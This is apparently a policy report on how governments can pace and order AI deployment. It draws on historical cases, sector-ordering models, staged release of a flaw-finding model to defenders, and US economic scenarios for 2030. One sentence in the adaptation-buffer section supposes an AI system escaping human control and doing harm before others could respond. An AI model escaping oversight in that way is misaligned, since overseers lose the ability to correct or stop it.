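The share of businesses using AI has grown slightly faster than businesses expected. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. By early October, 24.6% were using it. Larger firms are more likely to use AI. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function last winter, or 32% when weighted by employment. Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because the bureau broadened its question in November 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

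How much people use AI is a better test of the forecast. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of American work hours assisted by generative AI rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026. If the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points a year, it will reach half of all work hours in about 35 years. If it keeps growing by about 28% a year, it will get there in between eight and nine years. Seven quarters of data are too few to tell which path adoption will follow, and only the first would leave several decades to adjust.

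Other evidence is also mixed. In the Real-Time Population Survey, the source of the figures on work hours, fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by most of the workers who perform them. But people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, so workers may use it more widely as they gain experience.

Capability has grown much faster than use, judging by METR's estimates of the tasks models can complete. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument predicts this gap, so rapid technical progress alone doesn't refute it. AI agents could still shorten the later stages, for instance by learning a firm's procedures from its records and redesigning the work. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main limits, such as law and the risks of experimenting on real people, lie outside the technology.

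So far, their forecast has done well for ordinary work. But a planner shouldn't rely on it, because preparing too late would do much more harm than preparing too early. A government that prepares early will have paid for some training capacity it didn't yet need if adoption is slow, whereas more people will give up looking for work if adoption is fast and nobody has prepared.

### English enclosure

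Before enclosure, many English villagers farmed scattered strips in large open fields and grazed animals on common land. Landowners then consolidated the strips and fenced the land, often to raise sheep. From 1489, Tudor monarchs tried to restrain them. Parliament passed laws against destroying farmhouses and turning ploughland into pasture, and royal commissions investigated offenders. The laws set general rules, with no timetable for each village. Enforcement often depended on local magistrates, many of whom were landowners.

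In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Karl Polanyi argued that the Crown prevented a disaster by slowing enclosure enough for displaced people to find other work. Many historians called the laws against enclosure a failure because enclosure continued, but Polanyi argued that the rate of change can matter as much as its direction, and that a government may be able to slow a change it can't stop.

The historian J. R. Wordie's estimates fit this account, but they don't prove it. About 45% of England was already enclosed in 1500. Landowners enclosed only about another 2% in the sixteenth century, then 24% in the seventeenth, when Parliament repealed most of the restrictions. The laws may have worked, or enclosure may have been slow for other reasons, such as the rise in grain prices relative to wool after the middle of the sixteenth century, which made sheep less attractive. We can't observe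 what would have happened in England without the laws. Charles I also weakened the policy in the 1630s by fining enclosers but often letting them keep the enclosure, which raised money without slowing enclosure.

Parliament planned the later enclosures in far more detail. From the mid-eighteenth century it passed thousands of enclosure acts, and commissioners surveyed each parish and divided its land. People with legal rights received a share, but many who had only grazed a cow or gathered fuel by custom received nothing. Historians still disagree about the results. J. L. and Barbara Hammond thought enclosure ruined the village poor, while J. D. Chambers and G. E. Mingay argued that improved farming created work and that many small farmers survived. More recently, Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer found that parliamentary enclosure raised both crop yields and inequality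 in landholding. The commissioners' plans mainly protected people whose rights the law recognised, and a plan for AI could fail in the same way if only developers and large employers help to write it.

Polanyi's wider history also raises a problem of timing. According to Weston's summary in *The Next Great Transformation Needs a Great Transition*, industrial society changed first and built protections such as labour law and social insurance later, by which time many of the people who needed them most had died.

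### The China trade shock

American politicians knew decades in advance that freer trade would cost some workers their jobs, and they prepared for it. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) describes the history of their main programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 to give these workers income support, training and help with moving. To qualify, workers had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. For more than six years, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received.

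Congress loosened the test in 1974, and officials certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. After applications rose sharply, the Reagan administration cut benefits and applied the rules more strictly. The approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years. Congress didn't extend the programme to service workers until 2009, near the end of the surge in Chinese imports. It let the programme lapse in 2022.

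China's exports grew rapidly from the early 1990s and again after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compared American regions that faced more competition from Chinese goods with regions that faced less. Between 2000 and 2019, this competition reduced the share of the population working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, over half of the total decline. The share of people in any kind of work fell by about 1.3 points, or 86% as much, because few of the workers who lost manufacturing jobs found jobs elsewhere. The surge in imports levelled off around 2010, but the job losses persisted through 2019.

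Most people who lost work stayed where they were. Only immigrants and American-born adults aged 25 to 39 left the affected regions in noticeable numbers. Regions with few graduates and a narrow range of industries did worst. Autor and colleagues found a similar pattern in coal-mining areas, where employment was still low more than 25 years after the industry began to decline.

Economists dispute the size of the effect. AEI's *You Autor Know* argues that correcting problems in the original studies tends to reduce it by more than half, and the Cato Institute's *The “China Shock” Demystified* gives a more optimistic account of the episode. Regional comparisons show how much worse the exposed regions did, but not how many jobs the country lost, because cheaper imports may have created jobs elsewhere. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*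 attributes 59.3% of US manufacturing job losses between 2001 and 2019 to Chinese competition, but this national estimate is less certain than the regional comparisons. Models of the whole economy suggest a small overall gain for the US, although some regions became poorer.

The adjustment programme helped some people who got into it. One study found that participants who took training were 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to find work than those who didn't, though people who choose training may be more employable anyway. But the programme was so small that it had almost no effect on average incomes in the affected areas, according to Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock*. A larger and faster programme would probably have prevented some of the harm, but nobody can say how much.

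The US also had a trigger that could have slowed the imports. Until 2013, a rule let it restrict any Chinese product that was disrupting an American industry. A trade commission decided whether a product met that condition, but the president could still refuse to act. George W. Bush refused every restriction the commission recommended. Barack Obama approved one, a tariff on tyres in 2009, and economists at the Peterson Institute later estimated that it cost consumers about $900,000 for each job it saved. The rule therefore gave workers little protection, and using it more often might have been very expensive.

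Two lessons carry over to AI. A trigger should take effect automatically unless the legislature votes to stop it, and displaced workers shouldn't have to prove why they lost their jobs. Economists with payroll records for millions of people can't agree whether AI or something else is holding back young workers, so a dismissed clerk has little chance of proving what caused her dismissal.

### Fast and gradual reform after communism

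The collapse of communism offers evidence on both speed and planning, since governments had to replace a whole economic system with no precedent to follow. Poland moved quickly. On 1 January 1990 its finance minister, Leszek Balcerowicz, freed most prices, cut subsidies and made the currency convertible. Output fell by about 18% in two years and unemployment rose from almost nothing to 16%, but by about 1996 the economy was larger than before the reforms. Russia freed most prices in January 1992 and privatised some 15,000 firms in little more than two years. Its output had fallen by about 40% by 1998.

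Gradual reform had equally mixed results. Ukraine and Slovenia both moved slowly, but Ukraine lost more than half of its output while Slovenia had a relatively mild recession. In China, state firms in the 1980s continued to deliver fixed quotas at official prices but could sell anything extra at market prices. Planners needed little new knowledge because they could leave the old quotas in place. Lawrence Lau, Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland called it "reform without losers", since people kept what they already had while new markets grew.

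Jeffrey Sachs and Wing Thye Woo doubted that other countries could have copied China's gradual reforms. About seven in ten Chinese workers were farmers, so new businesses could recruit them without closing state factories. Most Russian workers were already in state industry or services. China's government could still enforce the quotas, whereas Soviet firms were ignoring theirs by 1991. Poland may not have had a gradual option either, because prices were rising by more than 50% a month in late 1989.

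Researchers also disagree about whether mass privatisation led to more deaths. David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee linked it to a rise of almost 13% in deaths among working-age men. John Earle and Scott Gehlbach found that the link disappeared after modest changes to the method.

These cases don't support a general preference for slow or fast change, partly because countries mixed the two. Poland freed prices overnight but sold its large firms slowly, which gave it time to write company law and train regulators. Russia privatised most of its large firms before it had courts that could protect shareholders. Supporters and critics of rapid reform now largely agree that such institutions mattered, but disagree about whether Russia could have waited for them. For AI, this suggests first deciding what has to exist before a use becomes widespread, such as an appeals process before an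 agency automates its benefit decisions. China's experience also suggests that slow schedules work only if the government can enforce them for years.

### The year 2000 computer problem

Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent years finding and correcting the affected programs. In 1998 President Bill Clinton appointed John Koskinen to lead the American effort. Federal agencies had to report regularly on their most important systems, and Congress limited the legal risk for companies that shared information about faults and repairs. The US Commerce Department estimated the country's total cost at about $100 billion.

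Very little went wrong on the day. The US temporarily could not process images from some spy satellites. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. That error shows the fault was real and could harm people where nobody had fixed it.

Experts disagree about whether all the spending on Y2K repairs was worthwhile. Countries that prepared late or spent little, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. The economist John Quiggin argued that many organisations could have waited and repaired systems as they failed. Defenders of the repair programme, including the software engineer Martyn Thomas, reply that engineers found and fixed many serious faults beforehand. The less prepared countries also relied less on old custom-built software and benefited from repairs that international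 suppliers had already made.

Repairing critical systems was probably worth the money, and some of the other spending was probably waste. A bank had good reason to act early, because a week without processing payments would have harmed millions of people, while an office could have waited to fix a printer that showed the wrong date. Planners had trouble knowing how much to do even though they had an exact deadline and the fault was well understood.

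### The conditions that made planning work

| Condition | Year 2000 problem | China trade shock | Polish reform | Tudor enclosure | AI deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known date | Yes | Entry date known, peak unknown | Yes, chosen by the government | No | No |
| Known fault and remedy | Yes | Job losses expected, but not their scale or location | Clear for inflation, much less so for state firms | Harm known, remedy disputed | Only for some uses |
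| Accountable body | System owners, with a national coordinator | Split between agencies, Congress and the president | Finance ministry | Crown, relying on local landowners | None for deployment as a whole |
| Decision-makers bear the harm | Mostly | Rarely | Partly | Rarely | Often not |

Fixing the year 2000 computer problem was easier because the deadline was known and nobody could postpone it. Engineers also knew what fault to look for and could test whether they had fixed it. Each system had an owner, and somebody checked on the owner's progress. Banks had an incentive to act because ignoring the problem put their own business at risk, whereas when a firm automates too early, the harm often falls on other people.

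AI deployment as a whole lacks all four conditions, but parts of it come closer to meeting them. If a new model can find flaws in a hospital's software, the fault and the remedy are known, the hospital is responsible for repairs, and the model's release sets an approximate deadline. Detailed planning makes sense in that case, but far less sense for deciding how many accountants a country will need in 2035.

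### A rule for choosing

The choice depends mainly on whether a measure can start working before the harm becomes serious. Let L be the time a measure takes to work once the government decides to use it. Let W be the time between the first measurable warning and serious harm. A trigger is useful only if

W > L.

On Levy Yeyati's faster path, displacement peaks after 2.2 years. Suppose the problem shows up in local waiting times after six months, which leaves 1.7 years before the peak (W). A government that can raise unemployment benefits in two months has plenty of time. But if a new training system takes three years to build, the government must start 1.3 years before the warning, when it still has no proof of a problem.

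This gives a rule that a planner can apply to each harm separately:

1. **Adapt as problems appear** if people can undo the harm quickly and cheaply. The curl project could stop paying for bug reports once the junk became unmanageable, so it didn't need a plan years in advance.
2. **Set a trigger** if the harm would be hard to undo but W is longer than L. The law should say what officials will measure, at what level the measure starts and when it ends.
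3. **Build the slow parts now** if W is shorter than L, and use triggers for the rest. Training centres and reliable local data belong here. The government should choose versions that would be useful without AI and that it could cancel cheaply.
4. **Write a detailed plan** only if the fault, the remedy and an approximate deadline are known and one body is responsible for the result.

Governments should combine triggers with early building to deal with most job losses from AI. The possible loss of human influence over the state also requires both, but more of the work should be done early because nobody has a reliable warning sign for it. A government can't set a trigger for something it doesn't measure, so it should first count the decisions that people still control.

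## Choosing the order of sectors, users and defences

Two plans that deploy AI at the same pace but in a different order can cause very different amounts of harm. Suppose a country gives a new model to its online shops and its hospitals a year apart, and the model has a fault that takes a year to notice. If the shops get it first, they publish some wrong product descriptions and the hospitals receive a corrected model, but if the hospitals get it first, the fault harms patients before anyone notices it.

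Order also affects jobs. If two large employers in the same town automate their offices three years apart, fewer people need retraining at once. Early uses can also change what happens later. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the first big changes will affect who has power and what tools people have for dealing with later ones, so it may be worth speeding up AI that helps people reason and coordinate. But it accepts that the order is hard to predict.

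A planner can influence which sectors adopt AI first, which users get a new model first, and which technologies developers build first.

### Sectors: waiting to learn about the risk

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so the best policy is to let sectors switch gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

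A sector should switch when

G > μ × λ × η × S.

G is the extra output that the new technology would bring this year. μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. S is the total the sector would lose over all future years by being stuck, with later losses discounted.

In their illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20% and set λ at 5% and η at 50%. They assume a disaster would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output. The two technologies start equally productive, but the old one improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. Full adoption then takes a little over 40 years. By their formula, about 3% of sectors should have switched after 20 years, 29% after 30 and 78% after 40. Adoption speeds up because the fear of a disaster fades while the benefits grow.

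These decades can't be taken literally because they depend heavily on the assumption that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. If the average were two years, the same formula would give full adoption in under 12 years.

### Online shops and secondary schools

The formula is easier to understand with two sectors that differ only in how easily they can stop using AI. An online shop that uses AI to write product descriptions can correct them and hire writers again, so suppose its chance of being stuck is 5%. Acemoglu and Lensman give language models in secondary schools as an example of a use that may be impossible to reverse. Pupils can't repeat the years they lost, so suppose the schools' chance of being stuck is 50%.

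Suppose also that each sector produces 100 a year now and would produce 120 with AI, and that a disaster would do damage worth three times the output with AI. A stuck sector would lose its old output of 100 and suffer damage of 240 a year beyond what it produces. With a discount rate of 4%, the first loss is worth 100/0.02 and the second 240/0.014, so S is about 22,100. The expected loss from switching this year is therefore

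0.20 × 0.05 × η × 22,100 = 221 × η.

For the shop this is about 11, less than the gain of 20, so it should switch now. For the schools it is about 111, so they should wait about 26 years, by the formula. If the schools could halve their chance of being stuck, for instance by keeping enough teachers who can run a course without AI, the wait would fall to about 15 years. Spending money to keep the switch reversible can therefore bring adoption forward.

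A more productive technology can call for slower adoption. If the new technology improved by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, S would rise to 125,000 and the shop's expected loss to about 63, so even the shop should wait. In this model, the damage grows with the technology's abilities. At 3.8%, it grows almost as fast as the 4% discount rate shrinks it, so damage in the distant future counts nearly as much as damage today. Most of the benefits also lie in the future, so a short delay loses relatively little of them. At this faster growth rate, full adoption takes almost 60 years in Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration.

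This result holds only if the damage is larger than what the technology produces and the growth rate is close to the discount rate. If the damage is smaller, faster growth calls for faster adoption. With a discount rate of 6%, the formula gives full adoption after about 24 years for the faster technology and 31 for the slower one, which reverses the result. Greater productivity can therefore justify either faster or slower adoption, depending on these conditions.

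Firms left to themselves adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, firms in the most dangerous sector would bear less than half of it and adopt AI after about 30 years instead of 43. Sectors may also adopt AI in the wrong order. Disinformation made with AI could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social network, which might then be among the first to adopt the technology.

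A single tax on AI can delay adoption in every sector, but it can't make the social network adopt last. A higher tax on dangerous sectors can, and so can temporarily banning AI in those sectors while the others are free to adopt it, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox. The ban requires less knowledge because a regulator only has to sort sectors into two groups, whereas the ideal tax requires an estimate of the damage in each sector.

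The weakest assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is that people learn equally fast whichever sectors have switched to AI. This is plausible for disinformation, which people can recognise before most firms use AI, but much less so for schools, because nobody will find out how AI affects pupils if no pupils use it. They acknowledge that experiments in a few sectors may be worthwhile. A planner could therefore start with volunteer schools that keep their old courses running, instead of keeping AI out of every school.

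### Users: giving defenders a head start

Staged release means giving a model to some users before others. The case for it is clearest in cybersecurity, where the same model can help people find flaws to repair or to exploit. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, argue that defenders' protection comes from having a better model than the attackers, and that giving both sides a better model may not help defenders at all.

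Defenders have to find a flaw, write a repair, test it and get users to install it, while attackers only have to find the flaw and write an attack. Suppose each step takes a month with an old model and a week with a new one. With the old model, attackers are ready in two months and defenders in four. If both sides get the new model, attackers need two weeks and defenders need four, so attackers still finish first. If only defenders get it, they finish in four weeks, about a month before the attackers.

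Landolt and colleagues found that early release to defenders was the best policy across the range of estimates they tried. But they took their estimates of what AI models can do from a panel of language models, so the general argument is more convincing than the numbers. Repairs also create a danger, because an attacker can compare the repaired program with the old one to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the update.

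Anthropic tried staged release on a large scale in 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme, launched on 7 April, that provided Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human, for defensive work. Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

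The partners found flaws quickly. By late May, Anthropic had counted more than 10,000 of high or critical severity. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times as many fixes as usual.

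*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best independent evidence. It uses public records of software flaws to compare companies in the programme with Chinese technology companies, which couldn't join. Companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix them. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%.

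The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell because companies disclosed many more flaws, while the number exploited didn't change. Mosk therefore gives good evidence that publishing the extra flaws didn't help attackers, and weaker evidence that the programme prevented attacks. The records don't show whether users installed the repairs. Anthropic chose the companies, and Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules, so some of the difference may have causes other than the programme.

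### Repairs that fall behind

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain, had much more trouble keeping up. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to these projects and knew of repairs for 97 (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of repairs for 629, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026).

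In the 164 days between those counts, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers repaired about three, so the backlog grew from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear it even if Anthropic reported nothing more. These figures may overstate the problem, because some reports are false alarms and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. But several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, so there is a real shortage of people to do the repairs.

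Security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), called the programme a fantastic public relations move and complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched. He also objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic replies that publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. That justifies keeping individual flaws secret, but it doesn't justify giving figures that outsiders can't check. After about five months, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 repaired flaws while its detailed list contained only 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws.

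Any staged release should account for the difference between partners such as Microsoft, which can assign more engineers to its own code, and volunteers who maintain small programs without that option. A plan that gives out a model for finding flaws should also pay people to repair them, or the early stage will mostly produce a longer list of known weaknesses. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source organisations, a small sum compared with the $100 million in credits for using the model.

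### Who gets to be first

Access was unequal from the start. Chinese and Russian companies couldn't join, and large American banks got the model before European ones. Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic would brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, about the dangers to banks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would get access. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools.

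How much unequal access matters depends on whose software needs repair. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, users in Frankfurt benefit as much as users in New York. But if a German bank has its own payment system, only the bank and its suppliers can repair it. A fair order would therefore start with the makers of widely used software, then go to organisations that can't benefit from anyone else's repairs, wherever they are based. Some excluded companies still gained indirectly. Mosk found that independent researchers who had worked only on the partners' code began reporting about two and a half times as many flaws in other companies' software.

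The other objection is that a private company decided who would be protected first. Several of the partners, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, had announced investments in Anthropic. Anthropic could act faster than an international committee, and the partners it chose run software that billions of people depend on. Its choices were therefore defensible for the first few weeks, but they become harder to defend the longer they last. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work. In October it moved to a scheme with three levels of access, which security teams can apply for.

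Governments can also change who has access at short notice. On 12 June Anthropic disabled two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers after the US government ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Some early users kept the older Preview model because access followed the export rule, "not merit", according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. A hospital that plans its repairs around a model needs to know that it won't lose the model halfway through because of an employee's nationality.

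### How long the head start lasts

A head start ends when attackers get an equally capable model. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time before this happens an adaptation buffer in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The first model with a dangerous ability may need an enormous computing centre, but the cost of reproducing that ability then falls quickly. Within a couple of years, a model with the same ability may run on an expensive home computer. Keeping the ability from everyone indefinitely would require more and more surveillance and work less and less well, so Toner would use the buffer to prepare.

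Recent estimates suggest that the buffer is short. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model whose weights anyone can download was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

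Suppose a government needs 12 months to repair the software in its hospitals and power stations, and starts when a new closed model appears. If the buffer before anyone can download a similar model lasts six and a half months, the government will have finished just over half of the repairs by then. With a buffer of three months, it will have finished a quarter.

It has several ways to close the gap:

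- **Start earlier.** The programme needs a lead of five and a half months. Restricting a new model to defenders before it goes on sale can provide some of it, and so can forecasting dangerous abilities before they appear.
- **Work faster.** The government would need nearly twice as many people, assuming they could divide the work.
- **Do the worst repairs first.** If a fifth of the flaws account for most of the danger, repairing those takes less than two and a half months, which fits even the shorter buffer.

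The last option takes the fewest resources, but it depends on knowing which flaws are worst. Garrity found that, among flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. A team that relied on Claude's ratings could postpone very few fixes.

Defenders can also use the buffer for measures that don't involve AI, such as training hospital technicians, stockpiling protective equipment or planning an emergency response. Toner doesn't claim this will always be enough. A new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, and if several dangers arrive at once, the buffers may all be too short. Her argument concerns people who misuse AI. A buffer offers little protection against a system that escapes human control, because the first such system could do harm before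 it spread to anyone else.

### Technologies: building defences first

A planner can also try to change which technologies exist when a danger arrives. Fist, Burga and Hwang of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, make this case in *Preparing for Launch*. They argue that AI progress depends on its starting conditions, such as which data are available and who funds the research. AI could help someone design a deadly virus or help doctors detect one early, and much may depend on which capability comes first.

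Companies have little reason to build some of these defences because most of the benefit would go to people who never pay for them. The same is true of many useful technologies outside defence. Fist and colleagues cite a list of medical technologies, including vaccines against malaria and against tuberculosis in adults, that could together save about 3.6 million lives a year. They want governments to pay for such work directly, and point to the precedent of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped produce a COVID-19 vaccine in nine months.

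The right order depends on how quickly a defence can reach people. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in days, so building defensive tools first may be enough in cybersecurity. A new vaccine or air-disinfection system takes much longer to roll out than a virus takes to spread. For biology, Fist and colleagues therefore also want some restrictions, such as requiring DNA synthesis companies to check their customers and the sequences they order.

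Building defences too early can waste money. Mathematicians can already prove that a piece of software is free of certain flaws. Doing this for all critical software would be extremely expensive today, but AI may soon make it cheap. In that case, a government should first fix the slow procurement rules that would delay the new software, then wait for the price to fall.

The hardest part is telling defensive work from offensive work in advance. A program that finds flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Anthropic has said that making safeguards that block attackers without also blocking defenders is a major challenge. A technology's eventual uses are also hard to predict from its developers' intentions. Fist and colleagues point out that the chips behind today's AI began as hardware for video games, and that Google's work on language grew out of a wish to improve search results and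 sell more advertising.

A more practical test is to ask what an attacker would gain by getting hold of the technology. An attacker would gain almost nothing from stealing protective masks, so a planner can fund them, along with vaccines and automatic updates, without much risk. A tool for finding software flaws would help an attacker a great deal and needs a staged release, even if its makers call it defensive. This test will miss some dangers, since vaccine research can also reveal how a virus spreads, but it is better than relying on a project's stated purpose.

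### A leak and a suspension

A careful order can still fail. In October 2026, security researchers using models from OpenAI and Google found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. They reported the flaws privately so that PHP's developers could write fixes before attackers knew where to look, but news of the flaws leaked before the developers had released the fixes.

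Site owners then had to choose between staying open to possible attack and limiting access. Limiting access turns away ordinary visitors as well as attackers, but owners can do it within hours, without waiting for a repair or anyone's permission.

The second case involved a use of AI that was already widespread. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Several cars had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides across the US. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

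Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to the company's own analyses. Taking all of them off the road would therefore probably have caused more injuries than it prevented.

But an average over millions of ordinary miles is weak evidence about what a car will do when police block a freeway. California's decision was sensible because it covered only the kind of road where the problem had appeared. The company's second freeway pause in a year suggests that it expanded onto freeways before its cars could handle some unusual situations.

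### What each stage needs

These cases suggest four things that a planner should settle before AI moves from one group of users or sectors to the next.

The first is an entry test. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of when to release open-weight models, recommends ending defenders' head start once they reach certain milestones, such as tested repairs and protected systems, rather than simply after a fixed period. This is right in principle, but rival developers won't wait for the milestones. If similar models will be public in six months, the test also needs a deadline, after which defenders have to assume that attackers have the same capabilities.

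The second is a monitor that can detect the harm before the next stage begins. This determines how large a stage has to be. If a harmful error occurs in a fraction p of cases, and monitors recognise every error, the number of cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is about

n = 3 / p.

A hospital tool that makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 patients therefore needs a trial of about 3,000. A trial of 500 would have a 61% chance of showing no mistakes, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that the tool was safe. The trial must also include the conditions of the next stage. For example, another million miles on quiet city streets would have taught Waymo little about freeway closures.

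Planners must also be able to reverse a step, which usually means paying to keep the old system working. A benefits office that automates its decisions could keep enough caseworkers to handle urgent claims by hand, and have them practise once a year. Some steps can't be reversed. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model should therefore come last and require the strictest entry test.

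Finally, someone must have the authority to reverse a stage and be able to do it quickly. California's regulators had that power over Waymo, and each website's owner had it during the PHP scare. For a powerful model, it could belong to the developer or to a national licensing body, but everyone involved should know in advance who holds it. Whoever stops a stage should also say what would allow it to restart. For Waymo, that could mean passing tests in mock freeway closures with police directing traffic. Without such a condition, a suspension could last for years because no official wants to be responsible for ending it.

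## Preparing incomes, work and taxes for several scenarios

Some people will lose work to AI whatever pace and order of deployment a government chooses. The government has to decide how to support them before it knows how many there will be, so its arrangements must suit several scenarios, including some in which AI changes little.

### Three versions of the US economy in 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) worked out what three sets of assumptions about AI would mean for the US economy by 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper.

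Their model divides workers into two groups. About 62% work in cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, and AI can take over some of their tasks. AI doesn't directly affect the others, such as electricians and builders. The share of the economy's tasks that AI affects is the share it could do multiplied by the fraction of that work people actually use it for. In the extreme scenario, AI could do 50% of all tasks and people use it for 60% of that work, so it affects 30% of all tasks.

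If a is the gain on each affected task, measured in logarithms, and workers receive 60% of national income, productivity rises by roughly

0.60 × m × d × a.

In the extreme scenario, a is 0.80, which means AI more than doubles productivity on a task. The formula then gives about 14%. Output rises by much more, because firms also build 56% more machines, data centres and other capital than they would have without AI.

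Firms then need fewer cognitive workers. Pay in those jobs falls, but too slowly to keep everyone employed, so firms lay people off. Most of those laid off have to look for work in the other group of occupations, where their job search is 17% as effective as in their own field in the modest scenario and only 4% as effective in the extreme one.

| US economy in 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
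|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected by AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive pay compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
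| Other pay compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios, and they don't think today's data can rule any of them out. The scenarios differ little until after 2027, so a government that waits to see which one is happening may have about two years left to prepare.

Most experts would probably consider the extreme scenario very unlikely. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists and AI experts what would happen if AI advanced extremely fast until 2030. According to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), the respondents expected annual growth of 3.5% by 2050, less than a quarter of the extreme scenario's rate. They also expected only 55% of adults to be working or looking for work, which would mean about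 10 million fewer jobs. The public's forecasts are less cautious. When Korinek and colleagues put American adults' survey answers into their model, the typical result was close to the substantial scenario.

The model omits several things that matter to a planner. It has no robots, and layoffs don't reduce demand. Displaced workers can't leave the labour force, and anyone who changes occupation immediately earns the going wage in the new one. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some outside economists doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, while others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show.

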